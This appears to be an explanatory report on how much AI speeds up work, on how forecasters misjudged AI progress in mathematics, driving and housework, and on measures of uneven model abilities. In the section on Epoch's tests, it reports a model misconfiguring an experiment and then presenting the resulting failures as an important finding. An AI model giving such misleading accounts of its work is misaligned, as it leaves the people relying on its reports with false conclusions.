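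Estimates of how much AI speeds up people's work are hard to interpret, even when they come from employees of an AI company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's employees estimated in October 2026 that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees had answered quickly in informal polls and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

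### Simple tasks

People can also waste time by giving AI tasks it does well. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of tasks that take less than five minutes, with 2,691 participants. Each of the twelve kinds of task had an easy and a more difficult version. For example, people had to name one Olympic medallist or five, or add either 27 and 56 or a string of seven numbers. The AI was GPT-4o, in a chat window below the answer box.

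When people could choose, they used AI for 47% of the tasks, while a separate group had said they would prefer to use it for only 33%. The gap was wider on the easy versions, where people used AI for 38% of the tasks but the separate group preferred it for only 20%. On five of the tasks, including 27 + 56, almost nobody in the separate group had wanted to use AI, but between 21% and 54% of the people given the choice used it.

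These figures may exaggerate how badly people predict their own behavior. The first group stated a preference, which isn't quite a prediction, and the two groups were different people. Yu and colleagues also counted anyone who sent even one message as using AI, including people who were only curious or checking an answer they already had.

The researchers measured the benefit of AI more directly by randomly assigning people to use it or work alone. Others had predicted how long the tasks would take.

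| | Alone | With AI | Time saved by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, all tasks | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual, all tasks | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Actual, easy versions | 60.2 seconds | 70.2 seconds | −10.0 seconds |

People accurately estimated how long they would take on their own but thought working with AI would be twice as fast as it was. The model's ability had little to do with this error. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, and reading and using the response took another 38. People underestimated *a* and *c* in the formula, while *f* was close to zero. An assistant that needed only a click might well save time on the same tasks.

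Saving effort was a better reason to use AI. People who had to use it rated their mental effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for those who worked alone. They had expected a larger difference, but someone willing to spend ten more seconds to think less can still reasonably use AI. In the study where people could choose, however, those who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who didn't, perhaps because people were more likely to ask for help with tasks they found hard.

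Habit seems to matter too. In the third study, some participants had to do two tasks with AI and others had to do two alone. Everyone then chose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The group that started with AI was also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, so Yu and colleagues can't say how much of the difference came from habit and how much from a mistaken belief about time. The study covered a single session, and the effect may not last.

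### Models that tie on a benchmark index

People also choose which AI to use, and a benchmark average can be a poor guide. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that Epoch's staff do, and Astra scored 65%, 17 points below Fable. None of the six fully met the standard for an employee on any task.

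*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an earlier round in October, which had eleven tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. For each task, Epoch listed what it would require of an employee and scored each model by the share of these requirements its work met. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%. If the November round was about as small, a few tasks could account for much of the 17-point gap.

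Models with similar overall scores can still have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. In software engineering, Fable led with 167 to Astra's 164.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 in OpenAI's results for Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, although Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026)). So Fable is not better than Astra at office work in general, and an organisation has to try both models on its own work to find out which suits it.

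The mistakes in Epoch's tests are less obvious than a miscounted letter. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on how much the models in its experiment could write that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. The models Epoch tested were relatively good at writing code and analysing data, so someone who had seen Astra do this work well might not think to look for such a basic mistake.

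Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the study of consultants, similarly writes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's unevenness is no longer a matter of simple errors, which makes it harder to describe. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. These are two people's impressions, but if they are right, users may not think to check whether a model has understood their request, because people who can solve very hard problems can usually follow instructions.

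A model that never meets the full standard can still be worth using. The formula assumes a person starts again after every failure, but correcting a draft often takes less time than writing one. If the earlier memo needs 30 minutes of corrections every time, using AI takes 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 minutes instead of 100. Employers could miss that saving if they read Epoch's result as a reason not to use AI. But if they read 65% as the share of the work AI could take over, they would overlook the time needed to find and correct the rest.

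### Work that people could have handed over

Harmful underuse is harder to document than overuse, because people who do a task themselves seldom find out how the AI would have done. In the laboratory experiment with a human-like and a "black box" AI, participants would have got fewer answers right by never using the AI than by always using it. The consultants' results suggest that refusing to use AI can hurt performance at work too. Those without GPT-4 took about 20 minutes longer on the shoe tasks and produced lower-rated work, and GPT-4 helped even the stronger half of the consultants. Someone who refused to use GPT-4 on the shoe tasks after seeing it get the brand case wrong would have given up these gains. But the consultants without AI had no choice, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would refuse to use it.

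People may have used AI both too much and too little in the study of simple tasks. AI saved 7.5 seconds on average but added 10 seconds on the easy versions. If both versions counted equally, it must have saved about 25 seconds on the harder ones. Yet people who could choose did 43% of the harder ones without AI. Some of them may have been faster than average or enjoyed the task, and losing 25 seconds is trivial. The same mistake would matter more on longer tasks. One developer in METR's second experiment estimated that a task took 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. If that is right, a manager who had banned AI because of the 2025 slowdown could have lost more than two working days on that task alone.

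Old failures can cause underuse in the same way. In February, a researcher at Epoch tried to automate parts of their job, and AI failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Hong and colleagues therefore dropped that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it. An organisation that stopped testing after the February failures might still make all its charts by hand.

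## How forecasters have misjudged the order and pace of progress

Most forecasters have underestimated what AI would be able to do years ahead, but the size and direction of their errors vary by task. Progress in mathematics is decades ahead of their predictions, while progress in driving and housework has fallen behind some of them.

Human projection could lead forecasters to misjudge the order of progress. If they assume AI will master tasks in the order in which people find them difficult, they will expect it to do chores soon and mathematical research in the distant future. AI should then master tasks that are hard for people earlier than forecast, and easy ones later. But forecasters could also have the order right and underestimate how fast AI improves, in which case it should master all of these tasks earlier than forecast.

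Suppose a forecaster expects AI to master an easy task in 5 years and a hard one in 30. If AI improves three times as fast as expected, it will master them in 20 months and 10 years, still in the expected order. If AI masters the hard task first, or takes more than 5 years to master the easy one, a uniform increase in speed can't explain it, so the forecaster was wrong about more than the pace.

### Forecasts and outcomes

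The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, an organisation that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the largest round, with 2,778 respondents. In the 2016 survey, the typical respondent gave AI a 50% chance of being able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee by around 2022, write a good high school essay by 2026, drive a truck by 2027, and match the best entrants in the Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, by around 2050.

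In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which forecasters predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be a year later. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, were hard for most people. MATH consists of problems from high school mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of exam questions. The other two tested programs on tasks that people find easy, which were recognising objects in photographs subtly altered to fool the program and recognising actions in short videos.

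The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants included subject-matter experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Most of the questions are about the distant future, but the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 out of 172 that already have answers.

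The most recent scores come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which covers the 18 months to October 2026. Todd, who writes about AI, checked predictions by researchers, superforecasters, company leaders and the public, as well as Todd's own. The table combines results from all these sources.

| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
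|---|---|---|
| **Hard for most people** | | |
| Best score on MATH in June 2022 | 12.7% (contest, 2021) | 50.3% |
| Best score on MMLU in June 2022 | 57.1% (contest, 2021) | 67.5% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters, 2022); 8.6% chance (experts, 2022) | July 2025 |
| AI matches the best Putnam entrants | Around 2050 (AI researchers, 2016) | 2026 at the latest |
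| Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, 2025) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| **Easy for most people** | | |
| Recognising altered photographs, June 2022 | 70.4% (contest, 2021) | 66.6% |
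| Recognising actions in videos, June 2022 | 73.0% (contest, 2021) | 75.3% |
| Folding laundry like a shop employee | Around 2022 (AI researchers, 2016) | Later than forecast |
| **Not a task** | | |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

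Every forecast about a task that people find hard was too slow, often by a wide margin. The forecasts about easy tasks were close on the two benchmarks but too fast for laundry, which AI researchers surveyed in 2023 still placed in the future. Putnam problems therefore came before laundry, the reverse of the order researchers had expected in 2016, and a uniform underestimate of the pace can't explain that reversal.

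The benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament show a weaker version of the same difference. Participants assigned probabilities to ranges of scores. Superforecasters gave 9.3% to the result that occurred on MATH and 7.2% to the one on MMLU, but 20.1% to the one on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test on which careful human readers score over 90%. Experts gave these results higher probabilities, of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% respectively, although the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Even on QuALITY, progress was faster than most participants expected.

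The participants didn't underestimate technology in general. They expected cheaper green hydrogen, for example, than industry has managed to produce.

Long-range forecasts make underestimation look more common than it is. If researchers expect AI to solve a problem in 2054 and it does so in 2026, their underestimate is clear immediately, but an overestimate would not be clear until 2054. Predictions for a fixed date, such as those in the contest and the tournament, avoid this bias because errors in either direction become visible on that date. Those forecasters also underestimated progress in mathematics, though by years instead of decades. The contest forecasters did not expect a score of 50% on MATH until 2025, but Google's model Minerva reached it in 2022.

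### Decades early in mathematics

In the 2023 survey, AI researchers expected AI to produce its first theorems publishable in top journals in 22 years. They expected it to solve a long-standing problem in 27 years, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are so difficult that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each (VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*). When AI Impacts repeated the survey fourteen months later, the typical estimate for solving such a problem was about 2054, a few years later than before.

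Over the same period, researchers moved their general forecast in the opposite direction. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the typical forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042. Researchers thus expected AI to surpass people at everything about 12 years before it solved a Millennium-type problem. The two forecasts don't quite contradict each other, because people can't solve such problems on demand either, and different respondents may have answered the two questions. But the gap fits the idea that researchers expected AI to master mathematics last because it is among the hardest things people do.

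The survey had a response rate of only 10%, and Portfolio notes that it probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies. AI Impacts took its names from conferences where these researchers publish less than they used to. They might have given earlier dates. About a year later, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned experts who were more optimistic, although their question was also easier. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the typical expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially in solving one, by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is about 4% for 2026.

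At the start of 2026, even a mathematician who followed AI closely had little reason to think 4% was too low. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto discussed the hardest problems AI could solve in Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. In January, Litt judged that models were at about the level of a contest problem, according to *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026). In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

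The results then came faster. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that OpenAI's next model had solved ten major open problems by August, using roughly $2,000 of computing at the company's usual prices. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. On 6 October OpenAI published solutions to 372 problems, at an average computing cost equal to about three hours of reasoning by a publicly available model (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026)).

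The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, proved it with a great deal of help from Claude and published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics said the next day that they had full confidence in the proof. In *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026), a physics student's claim to have found a fatal flaw nevertheless spreads widely among people who believe AI progress is mostly hype.

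djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, put these results in historical perspective by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, mathematicians and AI resolved 32 within six months of 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. The earlier record for a single year was four. If fewer than 32 fell in those 34 years, the average was below one a year, and the rate in 2026 was more than sixty times as high.

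One possible defense of the old forecasts is that AI is good only at finding counterexamples. A single counterexample disproves a general statement, and a computer can test far more candidates than any person could. The May 2026 result was a counterexample, a family of arrangements of points that did better than the conjecture allowed. If most of the later results were also counterexamples, forecasters might still be right that proving general theorems is far off.

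But most of the later results were not counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 problems, or 21%. One of the general proofs shows that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the spacing of the primes, has no zeros in a quarter of the critical strip. Mathematicians could previously rule them out only in a thin sliver of it.

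The same release also shows how much AI can't yet do in mathematics. OpenAI's agents solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems they were given, or about 9%. According to Leech and colleagues, 63% of these solutions are complete, and another 27% settle special cases. OpenAI hasn't published the problems its agents failed to solve, so nobody outside the company can check whether they were the ones mathematicians consider hardest. How hard a problem is for humans could therefore still predict whether AI will solve it, even though it was a very bad guide to when AI would start solving open problems.

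### Why low scores mislead forecasters

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. In 2025 Todd expected the best score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. The best score reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026.

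Todd gives a reason for such errors that is unrelated to what people find hard. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but forecasters tend to treat it as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%. The formula from item response theory gives nearly the same rule. Suppose a model starts three units of ability below the difficulty of a benchmark and gains one unit every few months. The lower row shows the predictions of someone who saw the first two scores and extended them in a straight line.

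| Units gained | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Straight-line forecast | 5% | 12% | 19% | 26% | 33% | 41% | 48% |

The model improves at a constant rate throughout, yet the forecast is 40 points too low at the fourth step and 47 points too low at the sixth. If the benchmark had been easier and the first two scores had been 73% and 88%, the straight line would have passed 100% at the next step, and the forecast would have been too high.

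The table of forecasts is harder to interpret because models usually start with low scores on tests that are hard for people. Straight-line forecasts will therefore underestimate progress on those tests most, even if the forecaster never thinks about human difficulty. MATH started at about 7% and MMLU much higher, and the contest forecasters missed by 38 points on MATH but only 10 on MMLU.

Todd made another mistake that looks more like projecting from humans to AI. Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having a new idea, so Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by December 2027. That gap exists among people, and many students who do well in contests never prove an important theorem. A forecaster who knows mathematicians will naturally expect AI to need as much extra ability, but AI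 proved the Riemann hypothesis less than eighteen months after winning a gold medal at the Olympiad.

Some people anticipated the change. Before the results of 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would search the literature, try thousands of conjectures at once, and suddenly solve many of them, including a few famous ones. AI could do this without being better than the best mathematicians at any particular problem, because a modest success rate across so many attempts would produce hundreds of solutions. This is roughly what happened in October. According to Todd, in July 2025 Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt also predicted great progress in mathematics, a forecast the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

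### What failures on easy tasks predicted

Critics of AI have often cited failures on easy tasks as evidence that a capability is far away. djbinder recalls that people mocked leading models for failing to multiply reliably, only a few years before such models began to solve open problems. This inference makes sense under the ability model from the mathematics experiments, since anyone who can't multiply is unlikely to do research in number theory.

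The ARC Prize Foundation published a more recent test, a set of small interactive games called ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People could solve every game, while the best models scored under 1%. A person with such a score would seem unable to learn anything new, yet within two months an AI disproved the conjecture about distances in the plane. The failure on the games was real, but it was very weak evidence of what AI could do in mathematics at the time.

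The March score also gave little indication of how long the failure would last. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, as ARC Prize confirmed. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Someone who concluded from the March score that AI lacked a basic human ability would hardly have expected it to acquire that ability in eight months.

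Astra's two results differ by almost 30 points, so the setup accounts for some of the remaining failures. A setup can determine, for example, what a model remembers from earlier moves, which nobody has to arrange for people who take the test. The standard score is therefore the better guide to how the model would handle an unfamiliar game without preparation. The adapted score shows what it can do when developers have removed such obstacles.

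ARC-AGI-3 also helps separate the two reasons forecasters might underestimate AI progress in mathematics. Its games are easy for people, but the first AI scores were close to zero. The scores then rose at least as fast as those on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, whereas they should have stayed low if AI were slow to master whatever people find easy. No scored forecasts are known for these games, so the results can't show what forecasters expected. They do show that fast progress can follow a low starting score on tasks people find easy as well as on hard ones.

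Publishing a benchmark may speed up progress on the tasks in it, because it shows developers exactly what their models fail at and gives them a public score to improve. Other tasks that people find easy get less attention, and the best models still make mistakes on some of them, especially those with pictures. When models stop failing at one well-known easy task, that is no evidence that they have stopped failing at the lesser-known ones.

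### Driving, housework and radiology

The best-known overestimates concern work in the physical world. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year. By 2026 other companies' driverless taxis carried paying passengers in several American cities. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* still described self-driving cars as "nowhere near ubiquitous". Musk had a commercial reason to be optimistic. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016, most of whom had no such reason, gave a more cautious date of 2027 for trucks, which may prove only slightly early or even correct.

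Driving is hard to automate because human drivers so rarely fail. American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for every road death, and a program that handled 99.9% of junctions correctly would be dangerous. Mathematicians can discard failed proofs and keep the correct ones, so an AI model that fails on 91% of the mathematical problems it attempts has still produced historic results. A forecaster who judged difficulty by how quickly people learn would overlook this difference and expect driverless cars long before machine-made proofs, since most adults learn to drive in a few months.

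Equally capable systems can become useful at very different times. Suppose one system writes proofs and another drives, and each succeeds at 90% of its tasks. The proof-writing system is already useful, because someone can check each proof and discard the bad ones. The driving system must cut its failure rate by a factor of a hundred thousand or more before it should drive unsupervised. A forecaster who asks only when AI will be able to do each task will predict similar dates for both, though the driving system may be ready many years later.

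Housework also requires hands that can feel and grip a sock, as well as software that recognises it. In 2016, AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by about 2022, even though they presumably knew Moravec's account of why people underestimate how hard such skills are, which was already decades old. When the company 1X opened orders for a household robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators control the robot remotely for chores it had not yet learned.

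In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for research on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. He was right about reading scans, the difficult part of the work, but wrong that hospitals would no longer need radiologists. Ten years after his forecast there are still plenty of them, and Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) cites a projection that their number will grow by about 26% over the coming decades.

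Hinton expected AI to master reading scans early, though doctors take years to learn it, so he was not ranking tasks by human difficulty. In a June 2026 interview quoted by Townhall, he gave two reasons for the mistake. One was that cheaper readings lead hospitals to order more scans. If AI halves the time a radiologist spends on each scan and doctors order twice as many, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before. The other was that he had pictured the job from a single example, a former student who didn't much like people and spent the whole day interpreting images. Other radiologists also talk to patients and colleagues.

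Forecasters have sometimes overlooked the parts of a job that people find easy. Someone listing a radiologist's skills will think of those that take years of training, but is unlikely to mention explaining a result to a worried patient. This oversight is related to human projection but produces a different error. A forecaster may correctly predict when AI will master the hard task and still expect the job to disappear too early, because they left out its other tasks.

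AI researchers give much later dates for automating jobs than for automating tasks. In the December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. Machines that met the first condition could presumably do every job too. Some of the 56-year gap comes from differences in how AI Impacts defined and worded the two questions, and its researchers say they can't fully explain it. An average date from such a survey is therefore weak evidence of what researchers believe. Comparing dates for two tasks that AI Impacts described in the same way, such as laundry and the Putnam, is more informative.

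### Whether forecasters were wrong about pace or order

Forecasters have underestimated the growth of AI revenue as well as progress in mathematics. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, put the largest AI company's yearly revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Ranking tasks by human difficulty doesn't explain these errors, because revenue depends on thousands of uses, both easy and hard.

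The length of software tasks that AI can complete also grew faster than expected. METR measures this by how long the tasks take a person. Most forecasters thought AI would complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. AI researchers have also come to expect faster progress. According to Portfolio, their typical forecast for when machines would surpass people at every task moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

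But most of these errors are small compared with the error in mathematics. Revenue was at least five months ahead of the forecast, and the length of tasks AI could complete was eight months ahead. AI researchers expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a Millennium-type problem, but it took 21 months, which is about 17 times as fast. If they had underestimated the pace of everything by the same factor, machines that surpass people at every task would have arrived in about one year instead of the 18 they expected, in early 2026. Epoch's tests on its own staff's work show that such machines still didn't exist in November.

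Experts also overestimated AI on software when they predicted the results of METR's 2025 trial with experienced developers. Musk expected too much progress in 2019, and company leaders have tended to be slightly too optimistic in recent years. Todd suggests that someone would have done pretty well by allowing six to eighteen months for what these leaders predicted would happen in six.

Forecasters therefore seem to have underestimated the overall pace of AI progress and misjudged its order, most clearly by expecting AI to handle laundry before the Putnam mathematics competition. It is less certain that they misjudged the order because they ranked tasks by human difficulty. Even without considering what people find hard, they could have expected too little in mathematics by extrapolating in a straight line from low scores, and too much in housework and driving by overlooking the need for robot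 hands or near-perfect reliability.

The simplest explanation for some forecasts is still that forecasters projected human difficulty onto machines. Examples are Todd's distinction between known problems and new ideas, and the forecast that machines would solve a Millennium problem only after surpassing people at everything. Projection does not explain Hinton's forecast about scans well. Mathematics moved fastest because models could be trained on answers that a program can check. Forecasters who paid attention to this when the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024 would have had a reason to bring forward their dates for mathematics without changing those for housework.

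These errors are difficult to correct because some forecasts were too late and others too early. A forecaster who has seen AI progress faster than expected in mathematics may shorten every forecast. Halving the expected waits from 2016 would have moved the date for the Putnam from about 2050 to about 2033, much closer to what happened. But it would also have moved the date for folding laundry from about 2022 to 2019, making that forecast less accurate.

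## Measuring a model's strengths and weaknesses to predict it better

People need to know where a model is strong and where it is weak to avoid expecting too much of it on some tasks and too little on others. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this, from a single number for how uneven its abilities are to a prediction of how it will do on each question.

### One number for unevenness

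Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind put different tasks on a common scale by comparing the model with people. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how much people differ. A result of 1 puts the model ahead of about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. Models are so far ahead of people on some tasks that a single result could dominate the index, so Morris and colleagues first limit each result to a range such as -3 to 3.

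A model that gets the same result on every task has an index of 0. Morris and colleagues' example uses AIME 2025, a contest of 15 problems for strong high school mathematicians, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, problems solved | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1, puzzles solved | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
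| Mathematics, in standard deviations | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning, in standard deviations | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's result in mathematics, for instance, is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two results, which is about 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tasks, and it is smoother because it improved more on the task where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker.

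Two tasks can only illustrate the method, and the result depends heavily on the comparison group. People who take the AIME are much better at mathematics than ordinary adults, few of whom could solve more than a problem or two. If ordinary adults were the baseline, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would then be about 2.0 and 1.3.

The index also depends on the choice of tests. A perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on the AIME but only 1.57 above it on ARC-AGI-1, so a model that never made a mistake on either test would still have an index of 0.47. Gemini 3 Pro could hardly improve on the AIME, so some of the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 may be due to the test's maximum score.

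The index also doesn't show where a model is weak. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's two results were swapped, its index would be the same, but users would have to watch for different mistakes. To decide what to use a model for, people need its full list of results by task, which Morris and colleagues call a jaggedness profile.

### One general ability

Some researchers doubt that models' abilities are so uneven, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The figure was 0.79 within the same category and still 0.68 across categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that whichever of two models scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on another about three times in four.

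Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago and summarised it with a general factor, a single score that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between test-takers. In people it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which reports 90% for 19 language models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half, using a more varied set of benchmarks that includes video, games and operating a computer.

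Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so comparing old models with new ones inflates these figures. Krakauer therefore also analysed shorter periods. On four benchmarks, the general factor explained 92% of the differences among eight models released in the year to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer suggests that models have become more specialised. But four models are too few to show this, because random scores for four models on four benchmarks would produce a factor that explains about 60% of the differences.

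Only one other pattern in Epoch AI's data stood out from noise, and it barely did. Models that scored high on this pattern were relatively good at long tasks on a computer and relatively bad at video and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, so Epoch AI called the pattern "Claudiness".

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, in which case a model with good scores should also do well on a task no developer has thought about. Or developers may work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all, and good scores would then do little to predict performance on such a task. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

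A strong general factor is compatible with extreme jaggedness, because we measure the factor by comparing models with each other and jaggedness by comparing models with people. These invented scores illustrate the difference.

| | Contest mathematics | Counting tangled loops |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 2% |
| Model B | 60% | 6% |
| Model C | 90% | 10% |
| Average adult | 5% | 96% |

In the table, one factor explains all the differences between the three models, yet each model is far better than people at mathematics and far worse at counting loops. So someone can consistently accept both jaggedness and an account with only one to three abilities, if the account only describes differences between models. The ADeLe Team, the group behind a rival evaluation method, argues that nobody can consistently accept both. But the team is right that the statistical method can't detect an ability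 that all the tested models have or all lack, because such an ability produces no differences between them.

Because of the general factor, other models' results are a useful guide to a new one. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. Across subjects, a model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the average results of the other models. Someone who knows that current models tend to misread pictures can therefore expect the same of a new model until tests show otherwise. But a subject average doesn't show which questions in that subject a model will get wrong.

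### Rating what each question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) make a prediction for each question. A 2024 study of 32 models, also led by Lexin Zhou, rated each question by how likely people were to fail it. The newer method, ADeLe, instead gives each question 18 ratings, each running from 0 for no demand to 5 or more.

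Eleven of the scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. The amount of work matters because ten simple sums are harder to get right than one, even though they require no more mathematics. For example, one classic puzzle is to predict where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. It might rate 4 for understanding other people's beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

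The researchers had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale, following written descriptions of the levels. They then gave the questions to 15 models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that don't demand a higher level on any other scale. A profile of a model's abilities across the scales can explain a surprising failure.

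| | Model's ability | Explaining a clause in a rental contract | Calculating interest on late rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The model should be able to handle the contract, because its ability exceeds every demand of that task. It will probably get the interest wrong, even though many tenants would find that easier than the legal language.

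The profiles of real models differed in ways that a single score would hide. Larger models had more knowledge, while reasoning models were better at logic, at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, at understanding other people. The ratings also show that a benchmark's name can be misleading. One set of civil service exam questions is meant to test logical reasoning, but it also requires a good deal of knowledge.

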